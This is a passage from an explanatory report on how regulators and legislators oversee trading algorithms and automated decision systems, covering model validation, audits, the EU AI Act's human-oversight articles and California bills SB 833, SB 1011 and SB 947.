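If a program's forecasts are right about half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points after 400 forecasts, so a drop of four points could be chance. After 10,000 forecasts the standard error is half a point, and the same drop is almost certainly real. A program that makes a forecast every minute reaches 10,000 in about 26 trading days, while one that makes a single forecast a day needs almost 40 years. Even the faster program may not run during a market crash in that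 time, so its results are little guide to how it would behave in one.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. Internal auditors would generally evaluate whether the bank's checks are rigorous rather than repeat the validation. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using the model earlier if it sets suitable controls, such as limits on its use.

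The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", as well as simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that forecasts prices but not an agent built on a language model, although the agent's behaviour is harder to predict. The guidance does not apply to market makers outside banking groups.

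Commentators disagree about what the omission means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks now have to work out the risks of agents for themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that regulators left AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework. The second reading fits the text better, since the regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. But bank examiners have no common standard for judging those controls.

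In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates America's national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future". More than seven months later, in early December 2026, there was no public sign of the request.

### The annual self-assessment

Article 9 of Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms in the EU to carry out an annual review. Each firm must assess its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, its arrangements for approving them, its plans for disruptions, and its overall compliance with the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit function reviews it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it.

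The article doesn't require firms to send the report to a regulator, although regulators can ask for it. In 2021 ICMA, the bond market's trade association, argued in its *Reply form for the Consultation Paper* that firms should continue to provide the report only on request, and that ESMA should not prescribe the format too closely. According to *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, many practitioners told ESMA that a lack of guidance made the reports too varied to be much use to regulators, but they also opposed a template, fearing it would lead to box-ticking.

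ESMA's 2026 briefing says firms should go through the regulation article by article, state whether they comply with each, and give clear reasons for their overall conclusion. This makes reports easier to compare, but a firm can still write "compliant" beside every article without testing much.

Neither the regulation nor its parent law mentions AI, but ESMA expects national regulators to assess how firms take account of AI in the annual review. ESMA also argues that a firm's algorithms should be explainable, because the regulation requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of them. That is hard to reconcile with the trading industry's view that explaining a learning model has practical limits. A firm could partly satisfy ESMA by showing how the model's orders change when, for instance, trading volume doubles. ESMA's briefing isn't binding, so no court is likely to settle the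 point soon.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to review the effectiveness of their market access controls at least once a year, following written procedures. The broker keeps a record of the review and the chief executive's certificate. SEC examiners can inspect both, but the broker doesn't have to file either. A consultant quoted in the study of UK firms had seen the SEC pay more attention than the FCA to harmful interactions between algorithms. Another interviewee described British reviews as concerned with monitoring and proper sign-off. These are only two people's impressions, but a review of sign-offs would probably miss two programs that cause harm only when they trade with each other.

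### What happens inside British firms

*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* is based on 2021 interviews with 19 people who worked for or with British investment firms, or regulated them. Britain kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after Brexit, so the findings are relevant to the EU too.

Several interviewees described reviewers who depended on the people they were meant to check. A senior compliance professional said that most compliance staff do not come from algorithmic trading, so they rely on what programmers tell them. Another interviewee had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of their career but could not read code. Some firms kept a register of their algorithms, as the FCA recommends, but staff still needed some technical knowledge to understand the entries.

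Firms' efforts varied widely. One hired consultants a month before the rules took effect in January 2018 and asked them to do the minimum. Another slowed down some algorithms to avoid the stricter requirements. A slower program is easier to supervise, so the rule may have done some good even in this case.

None of the interviewees could recall a serious incident caused by poor checks before launch, which may mean that the checks worked or that the firms were lucky. The interviewees also came from the researcher's own professional network, and people who agree to discuss compliance may work for better-run firms. The study lists complacency, fatigue, cost-cutting and limits too loose to stop much among the main dangers.

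A former FCA official predicted that it would take a flash crash or a similar problem to make the regulator work on algorithms again. The Citigroup error followed in May 2022, and Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* mentions a review of firms' algorithmic trading controls that the FCA published in August 2025. The timing fits the prediction but doesn't show that the error prompted the review.

The study also summarises 15 earlier interviews about a German law on high-frequency trading that inspired many of the EU rules. Some small firms openly failed to comply because they did not understand algorithms they had bought from suppliers. Yet some interviewees thought the law had made trading firms more professional.

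### Records that connect an order to a program and a person

Reviewers depend less on what programmers tell them if they can look up what a program did. EU firms must tag each algorithm with a unique identifier and report which person or algorithm decided to trade and which carried out the trade. If a firm sells 300 shares at 10:15, its report might show that algorithm 4471 decided to sell and algorithm 2093 placed the order. The firm's own records should show who authorised each algorithm.

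Tags help only if firms agree on what counts as one algorithm, and "creative interpretation" was common, according to the German interviews. A regulator can't tell which program caused a problem if a firm gives 50 of them the same tag, and it gets more tags than it can keep track of if a firm creates a new one for every change of setting. ESMA has tried to settle the related question of what counts as one trading strategy, which it defines as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective.

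A learning program can keep its tag while its behaviour changes. To find out why it sold those 300 shares, an investigator needs a saved copy of the version that was running at 10:15 and the data it had just received. For an agent built on a language model, the investigator also needs its instructions, what it had read and what was in its memory. Even then, the agent may not give the same answer twice, so a record of what it did at the time is more reliable than a rerun.

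### Can a regulator usefully read an algorithm?

Regulators could try to examine trading programs before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's 2011 draft of MiFID II would have required firms to describe their algorithmic strategies to a regulator at least once a year. *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems* (Cliff, 2011), a review commissioned for a UK government project, concluded that this requirement would be ineffective, unworkable or both.

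One problem is deciding what a description should contain. The owner of a program that calculates an average price could say that it averages the last 100 prices, list the steps (add the prices, then divide by 100), or hand over the code. Mistakes can make these three differ, so only the code shows what the computer is doing, and even that may depend on other software and on the hardware. At Knight, an accurate description of the new function would have been wrong about the eighth server, which was still running the old code.

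An annual report would also be easy to get round. A firm could describe one algorithm on 1 January, replace it on 2 January and leave the regulator unaware of the new one for almost a year. If firms had to report every change instead, regulators would be flooded with descriptions, especially of programs that learn.

Cliff's largest objection is cost. To judge whether an algorithm might disrupt the market, a regulator would have to simulate how it interacts with all the others and with human traders. Cliff compared this to running a national weather service and estimated that such a system would cost several hundred million euros per country to set up and close to €1 billion a year across the EU to run. These figures come from an analogy, and AI tools that read code have since made part of the work much cheaper. But a regulator would still have to predict how people and programs react to one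 another in a crisis, which no tool can do reliably.

The final law dropped the compulsory annual description. National regulators may ask for one regularly or when they need it.

A similar plan failed in the United States after a dispute over source code, the human-readable text of a program. *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age* (Scopino, 2015) proposed that more automated futures traders should have to register and that their algorithms should be identifiable. Scopino worked for the futures regulator, the CFTC, but wrote in a personal capacity. Later that year the CFTC proposed Regulation AT (for "automated trading"). It would have required registration, risk controls, and the retention of source code, which the CFTC or the Department of Justice could inspect without a subpoena.

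Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret, that a leak could ruin them, and that a subpoena at least let them contest a demand for it. As a compromise, the CFTC proposed in 2016 that its commissioners would have to approve any request made without a subpoena. Opposition continued, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

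The argument over code probably received more attention than it deserved. Investigators worked out most of what happened in the flash crash from records of orders and trades, which also show how firms affect one another. Code matters more when the fault is inside one firm, as at Knight, and a regulator can demand the code during an investigation.

Inspectors can also check a program without reading it. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a program's files, and changing even one character produces a different hash. If validators record the hash of the version they tested, an inspector can compare it with the hash on every live server. At Knight, seven servers would have matched and the eighth would not. For a learning program, the hash must include both the code and the numbers the program has learned. A match shows only that the firm is running what it tested,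 so someone must still judge whether the tests were good enough.

### Inspecting newer AI

IOSCO's toolkit of May 2026 gives market regulators questions to ask about AI in four areas: suppliers, disclosure, governance, and record keeping and reporting. It also suggests indicators for tracking how brokers, fund managers and other firms use AI. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director of standards development, described how the questions might work during a visit on a podcast from the British fund managers' trade body (IA talks AI, *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit*, 2026). A firm should be able to show how it chose its AI supplier and how it monitors the system, that it understood what it was buying, and that people intervene and can stop the AI if necessary.

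On the podcast, Nathanail thought it would be a mistake for firms to try to use contracts to share responsibility with the companies that build AI models, because the firm decides what data the model can access and how to use it. The firm should be the one that answers to the regulator, but it can't answer questions about a bought model if the supplier won't tell it anything. The contract therefore still has to give the firm and its auditors access, as ESMA expects of contracts for outsourced trading algorithms.

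The toolkit isn't binding, and regulators have limited means of checking the answers. They collect most of their data through routine reports, inspections and regular contact with firms, according to IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026). Only a few of those surveyed said they monitor anything in real time, and most do not use AI in their own monitoring. An inspector who visits every few years will therefore see mostly what the firm has chosen to record.

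India has relied more on outside auditors. A 2013 circular from its market regulator, SEBI, required brokers that offered algorithmic trading to have their systems audited every six months by someone with a recognised qualification in information systems. In June 2025 SEBI proposed guidelines under which firms would also periodically send it accuracy results and audit reports for their AI models. These reports would let SEBI compare firms. But an auditor with a qualification in information systems may understand computer controls and still not be able to recognise a program that has learned to spoof.

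California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess the safety of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. A state agency will oversee requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The law isn't specific to finance, and a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. It could still give financial regulators a list of vetted assessors if they later made audits compulsory.

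### Making auditors independent and competent

The firm employs or pays the people who do most of these checks. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's work has a reason to overlook problems, even without any dishonest agreement.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment that changed this for some factories. Their auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment made several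 changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed.

A financial regulator could copy this arrangement by charging trading firms a fee, assigning the auditors itself and receiving their reports directly. British regulators can already appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense, but they use this power case by case. Repeating an audit is harder in finance, because no single instrument can measure a trading program's safety the way one can measure smoke from a chimney.

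Regulators could instead test the auditors with planted faults. Suppose a regulator puts 20 known faults into a copy of a firm's system, and the auditor finds 14 of them along with seven real ones. If the real faults were about as hard to find as the planted ones, the auditor found roughly 70% of both, so the system had about ten real faults and the auditor missed about three. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, but it gives the regulator some idea of how much to trust a clean report.

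Requiring auditors to be more independent can make it harder to find competent ones. The people who understand a trading program best usually work for the firm or its supplier, and an auditor with no ties to the industry may know too little to ask difficult questions. The compliance professional in the British study wanted to recruit reviewers from trading and programming floors. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may hope to return to better-paid trading jobs. A rule that bars them from working for a firm they have recently audited would reduce that conflict of interest, though the auditing job would have to pay more to attract them. The study itself recommends compulsory qualifications for key staff.

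It also proposes that Britain regulate the suppliers of trading software directly. A supplier would commission periodic outside reviews of its product, stress test algorithms on data pooled from its clients, and organise joint exercises in using kill functions. That would suit small brokers, which can't afford experts to examine software that many other firms also use. But if the reviewer missed a fault, it would remain in every client's software, so each firm would still need its own position limits and a supervisor able to stop the program.

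## Laws that require human review of AI decisions

An auditor may examine a program for only a few days a year, but the program makes decisions every day, so some legislators have tried to involve a person in the decisions themselves. The European Union's AI Act and three California bills take quite different approaches, and whether a reviewer can do anything useful depends on small differences in wording.

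### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

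- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Together, the two articles cover four of the five parts of qualified oversight: an identified person, competence, information and authority. Neither mentions the fifth, time, although a court might decide that "support" includes it.

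Suppose the bank's model scores 1,000 loan applications a day and recommends refusing 300. An employee trained by the bank can override any score and switch the model off, but looks at only 20 refusals a week and otherwise watches the averages. This may well satisfy both articles. They require a person who is able to step in, which in the terms used for trading programs is a human on the loop, but they don't require anyone to read an application before the bank refuses it.

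The Act goes further only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera images. Generally, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for credit.

The duty to stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list, since a warning did not fully protect the clinicians in the knee scan experiment.

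### Credit is covered, but trading is not

Annex III of the Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. They include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. The list also covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. It leaves out loans to companies, car insurance and the detection of financial fraud.

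The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes a model that refuses someone a £4,000 loan but not trading programs, even one that could lose a bank £400 million. There is some logic to this, because the Act is mainly meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Human oversight of trading in the EU therefore still depends on MiFID II and its detailed regulations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system that closes a gas valve when the pressure drops clearly qualifies. A system that only schedules power stations as cheaply as possible has no safety purpose, because the regulation excludes pure optimisation, but it might still qualify if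 its failure could cut off a hospital's electricity. An electricity company therefore can't tell from a system's purpose alone whether it qualifies.

The same regulation weakened a duty that applies to all AI, including trading programs. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers, but only for high-risk systems.

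The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

Some systems will stay exempt after the deadline. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one copy of a model before then, it can keep supplying that model without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A software company therefore has a reason to release its credit model in November 2027, before the deadline. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend heavily on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

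### California's bill for state agencies

California's SB 833 would have required more direct supervision than the AI Act. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. When an AI system helped run critical infrastructure, a person would have had to monitor it in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out, according to *SB 833* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill and its proposed amendments.

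The duty applied only to an "operator", which meant a state agency. Private banks, brokers, exchanges and utilities had no duties under the bill, even though its definition of critical infrastructure included energy and financial services. One of the committee's examples was a plan by the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, to manage power outages with AI. But that body is a non-profit corporation, so it was doubtful that the bill covered it.

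The other limit was an exception for cases where the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system. The agency could then review the system's actions periodically instead. The committee valued this flexibility, and some systems need it. For example, California's transport department has tried out AI-powered traffic signals. If such a system changed the lights at each of 500 junctions once a minute, and a person needed ten seconds to approve each change, the department would need more than 80 people approving changes without a break.

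But approval slows down almost any automated system, and agencies often buy these systems for their speed. An employee of the agency that wanted to use the system would have decided whether the disruption was substantial. The bill set no minimum frequency for the periodic reviews, so an agency could have replaced approval of every action with a yearly look at the records.

Systems under the exception would still have been monitored in real time, but the bill did not expressly give the person monitoring them the power to stop them, a power that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 833* (2025), shows that an earlier draft instead exempted existing systems that human oversight would destabilise by pausing them. That exception was stricter, but it would have exempted qualifying systems from monitoring as well as approval.

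The oversight staff would have taken a yearly course in AI safety and risk management from the state's Department of Technology. A general course could teach them about automation bias, but not how a particular traffic system fails. They would also have assessed each system once a year, including whether the agency was complying and whether the system could cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 of property damage, so they would have been judging their own work. The department would have received a summary, which the public could not have obtained under the state's public records law.

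Agencies' reports about themselves were already open to doubt. The Department of Technology had asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said they used none. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the widespread use of AI in state government.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced better evidence by requiring organisations to report serious AI incidents, including whether human oversight had helped to detect or prevent them. Technology companies objected that the reports could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and McNerney dropped the requirement, partly because it might conflict with related bills.

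The bill stalled in the Assembly in 2025, and on 13 August 2026 a committee there held it back from a vote. Cost may have been one reason. The state's fire service reported that it already used human oversight for its AI tools, but could not estimate what the assessments and reports would cost. The California Legislature's analysis put the possible cost at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

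### SB 1011 and the switch that cannot wait

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which concerned electricity and gas utilities, including private ones. The first attempt, SB 833, had stalled (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*).

As introduced, the bill required a person to review and approve every output of a high-risk automated decision system. If the output amounted to an engineering decision, such as changing how a circuit is configured, that person had to be a licensed engineer. The bill also prohibited high-risk systems that could take actions or update records by themselves. Unlike SB 833, it had no exception for disruption.

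The problem was the list of high-risk actions, which included switching and "fault isolation". *SB 1011* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of this version, concluded that the version would cover automatic reclosers and gas shut-off valves.

A recloser is a switch on a power line that reacts to faults. When a branch falls across the line and the current surges, the recloser cuts the power within a fraction of a second, waits briefly and switches it on again. If the branch has dropped clear, customers may notice only a flicker. If the surge returns, it cuts the power again, and after a few attempts it leaves the line off until a crew arrives.

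The bill was meant to make the grid safer, but it would have required a person to approve the first power cut. If a recloser acts in a tenth of a second and a person needs 40 seconds, the surge lasts 400 times as long, and it could start a fire if it passes through a tree above dry grass.

Some gas shut-off valves close automatically when pressure changes or when sensors detect an earthquake. If a law required human review before each valve closed, and one reviewer spent 30 seconds on each of 200 valves after an earthquake, the last would close 100 minutes later.

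The bill covered only systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decision-making". A utility could have argued that this left out reclosers, since people had never decided case by case whether to cut power to each line. But relying on this argument would have been a large legal risk, because the bill expressly excluded spam filters, firewalls and calculators and did not exclude reclosers.

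The bill also required utilities to test a system before normal use for 18 months, or another period set by the regulator, with a person approving every change. It did not specify whether this applied to equipment already in service. The committee warned that the bill could keep utilities from using essential tools and from following their own wildfire plans. The bill could also have affected control systems that utilities use to trade electricity in real time.

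The bill applied the same approval rule to other high-risk systems, and it suited them much better. These included systems that change maps and equipment records. If an AI system moves a gas pipe two metres on a map, an engineer can check the change the next day, before a crew digs there. The bill also applied the same rule to both of a recloser's decisions, cutting power and restoring it. Cutting power is urgent, but restoring it can sometimes wait, because restoring power to a damaged line can start a fire and customers can usually manage without electricity while someone checks.

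### How the bill lost its detail

The labour unions that sponsored SB 1011 argued that small errors in maps, records or control recommendations could grow into wildfires or gas leaks. They also feared that AI would displace the engineers and field workers who knew how to prevent such accidents. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but Bainbridge made the same argument about lost expertise for automation in general. Publicly owned utilities, which had an interest in limiting their costs, replied that the bill would be a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems, including some they had used for years. The committee largely agreed with the utilities about the equipment.

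In April 2026 the bill's supporters rewrote it. It now covered "artificial intelligence models" instead of automated decision systems, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities, would set the standards by 2028. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) lists four conditions that every reviewer had to meet:

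- relevant expertise in the area the AI affects;
- enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output properly;
- authority to reject, change or postpone the AI's proposal without suffering for it;
- freedom from workflows, performance targets or pressure that make rejection impractical.

These conditions come closer to qualified human oversight than anything in the AI Act or SB 833, because they include time for review. The last one would also help the trader who has to approve 600 orders a day, because a right to refuse does little good under such a target. The April version also required utilities to show that they had enough reviewers to keep the review from becoming "nominal".

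On 14 May, less than a month after the four conditions were added, the Senate's budget committee removed them and left the details to the utilities commission. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026) says that more flexibility could reduce the state's costs, and estimates the commission's costs under the amended bill in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which required human review for AI that was "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact", but defined none of these terms. The text also kept a duty to employ enough staff for "meaningful" review, and let the commission decide how many were enough.

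There is a reasonable case for leaving such details to a regulator, because a commission can examine a recloser and a mapping tool separately, while legislators have to write one sentence that covers both. But the four conditions were about the reviewer rather than the equipment, so they would have made sense for almost any decision a person reviews.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which argued that the new definition of "artificial intelligence model" still covered long-standing systems for managing outages and power stations. The definition required a system to "infer" how to produce its outputs, so it probably excluded a simple recloser with a fixed trigger. By the same reasoning, a law that used this definition would not cover a fixed-rule program like Knight's router. Other opponents were the gas and electricity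 companies and the state board that licenses engineers.

On 28 May the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The full Senate never voted on it.

### SB 947 and automated dismissals

McNerney's bill about work, SB 947, is the only one of the three bills to become law. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting that it would require "unfocused" notices from businesses that used even harmless tools, as HR Dive reported. He signed the narrower SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

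SB 947 prohibits employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

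An earlier draft was stricter and required an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system's output even to assist with a dismissal, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data as the system.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker who scanned 60 parcels an hour against a target of 100. The reviewer opens the scanner's log, finds 60 parcels an hour and confirms the recommendation. The shift supervisor knew that the scanner was broken, but the reviewer didn't ask. The law allows the reviewer to consult supervisors, colleagues, personnel files and the employee's own work, but doesn't require it. Online customer reviews can also count as corroboration, even though the earlier draft prohibited employers from using customer ratings as the main input.

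The law therefore only partly prevents rubber-stamping. A reviewer has to do more than click "approve", and the dismissal can't go ahead on the system's output if they find nothing to support it. But someone asked to corroborate a decision may look mainly for evidence that supports it. The law also has no equivalent of the four conditions in SB 1011. It doesn't require training or a minimum review time, and it doesn't protect the reviewer from an employer who wants the dismissal to go through.

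Once the worker's side shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the law. This gives employers a good reason to record what the reviewer looked at. The employer must also give the employee written notice that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them.

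The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors handle enforcement. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large employer, although a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that amendments removed an express right for workers to sue, changed "worker" to "employee", and removed "deactivation", the term for cutting someone off from a work app. As a result, many app drivers and couriers who are independent contractors are probably not covered, although software may decide more about their work than about most people's.

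| Text | Who must comply | What a person must do | Time for the review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Not mentioned | Law; applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| SB 833 | State agencies | Monitor in real time; approve each action, unless that is too disruptive | Not mentioned | Held in committee, August 2026 |
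| SB 1011, February version | Electricity and gas utilities | Approve every high-risk output | Not mentioned | Rewritten in April 2026 |
| SB 1011, April version | Electricity and gas utilities | Review and approve AI under the commission's standards | "Sufficient" | Conditions removed in May 2026; bill then inactive |
| SB 947 | Employers | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision based mainly on a system's output | Not mentioned | Law; applies from 1 July 2027 |

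### Which decisions can wait for a person

SB 947 works as far as it does because a dismissal can wait. If the review takes two days, the employer pays two more days' wages. Reviewing a decision before it takes effect is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of the reviewer's time + cost of the delay

Suppose 5% of a system's recommended dismissals are wrong, a reviewer catches half of those, and each wrongful dismissal has a total cost of $40,000. Review then prevents an average of $1,000 in losses per case. If it takes three hours at $60 an hour and delays the decision by two days at $200 a day, it costs $580. But much of the $40,000 falls on the worker. An employer that counts only its own share, say $10,000, gains $250 from a review that costs $580, and would skip it unless the law required it.

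By the same calculation, reviewing a market maker's prices isn't worthwhile even if the delay costs nothing. If one price in 100,000 is wrong, each error costs $1,000, and a reviewer catches half the errors, each review saves an average of half a cent but takes ten seconds of the reviewer's time, which costs about 17 cents. For a recloser, the delay alone can cause a wildfire.

Lending falls in between. If the bank had a person spend ten minutes on each of its 300 daily refusals, the reviews would take 50 hours a day, the work of between six and seven full-time employees. Most applicants could tolerate the slightly longer wait. Many large payments can wait too. A law could reasonably require a person to approve these decisions in advance, provided that the reviewer has evidence besides the system's own data and enough time to read it.

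## Drafting a law on qualified human oversight

Even a reviewer with good evidence and enough time may not improve on the machine's decisions. A law that assumes the reviewer will improve them can do harm, because people will then trust the system more than they should. This criticism applies to many existing oversight rules, so a drafter has to deal with it before choosing any wording.

### The case against oversight rules

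Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents, from laws and bills to software manuals, that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. They take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does.
- Fourteen emphasise a person's discretion to override the machine. Ten of these concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect.
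- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. A requirement that overseers have real discretion is harder to evade, but people often use discretion badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the documents that require meaningful oversight defines it. Many recommend explaining the algorithm to its overseers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

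Green also argues that oversight rules protect the people who chose the system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so the decision to use it deserved more of the blame.

Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to assume that human oversight doesn't work until experiments show that it does. It would test the oversight on members of the public, then on the professionals who would do the job, and keep measuring how well it works after launch. It would also have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and the public or an elected body would have to approve. Green would prohibit some uses outright, however good the oversight.

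Later research partly supports this. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise. But a trading supervisor only has to notice when the program has gone wrong, not forecast prices better than it does.

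Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. The criticism applies most strongly to a clerk who approves loan refusals one by one, and much less to a supervisor who can shut down a whole trading system or a manager who sets its limits a week in advance. The demand for evidence makes sense for all of them, since nobody has properly tested how well people supervise trading programs.

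### Proposals for finance

Two academic proposals deal with finance directly. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024) compares the EU's trading rules with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which don't include trading programs. Azzutti finds the Act more demanding on data quality, technical documents and human oversight. Under the trading rules, a firm is judged mostly by what its programs do in the market, and it assesses its own compliance. These rules give weak protection against a program that learns to manipulate prices, because in most countries manipulation is illegal only if somebody intended it.

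But Azzutti doesn't want to treat all trading AI as high-risk. That would raise costs even for harmless programs, drive out smaller competitors and overload regulators. Azzutti proposes grading each program by its methods (how opaque and independent it is), its capability (what it can do in the market) and its materiality (how much damage could follow). An earlier paper by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, also rejects a single rule for every use. Azzutti calls the grading scheme preliminary, and it has no agreed scales or weights.

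In *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets* (2022), Duke University law professor Fletcher and co-author Le propose building on FINRA's registration of algorithm developers and making the registered person ultimately responsible for the algorithm's failures, even without deliberate misconduct. They also want regulators to check the data a model uses, but think this would be pointless without access to the model's source code.

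Lending provides a precedent. Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers, had to give the US consumer finance regulator its source code and test results, and report significant changes before making them. In return, the regulator said it had no present intention of acting against Upstart over its use of unconventional data. Fletcher and Le also consider licensing each AI system, much as the US regulates medicines. They accept that this would be expensive and that every update might need a new licence. They distrust self-regulation more, because it relies on an industry putting the public's interests ahead of its own.

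Azzutti's grading is useful for deciding how much checking a program needs. Making one developer answer for every failure is harder to defend, because a developer can write sound code that another team installs badly, and usually doesn't decide how many people supervise it.

### Which systems the law covers

The model wording in the rest of this section is an illustration and comes from no existing law or bill.

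The law should define its coverage by what software can do. A law limited to AI would miss conventional programs that follow fixed rules, and one limited to fully automated decisions would have the loophole that Green describes. Nor should the law simply average Azzutti's three grades to decide coverage. A fixed-rule order router would score low on methods but high on capability and materiality, so its average might fall below the threshold. The possible damage should determine whether the law applies, and the methods can determine how much testing the software needs.

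> *Illustrative clause 1.* This Act applies to software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions to trade, lend, move money or operate essential equipment, if a fault could cause serious harm with the software's automatic limits switched off. It applies whether or not the software uses artificial intelligence, and whether or not a person approves its decisions. A firm must count all copies of the same software together.

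Without the phrase about limits, a firm could claim that its limits made the software harmless, that the Act therefore didn't apply, and that it no longer needed the limits.

### How closely a person must be involved

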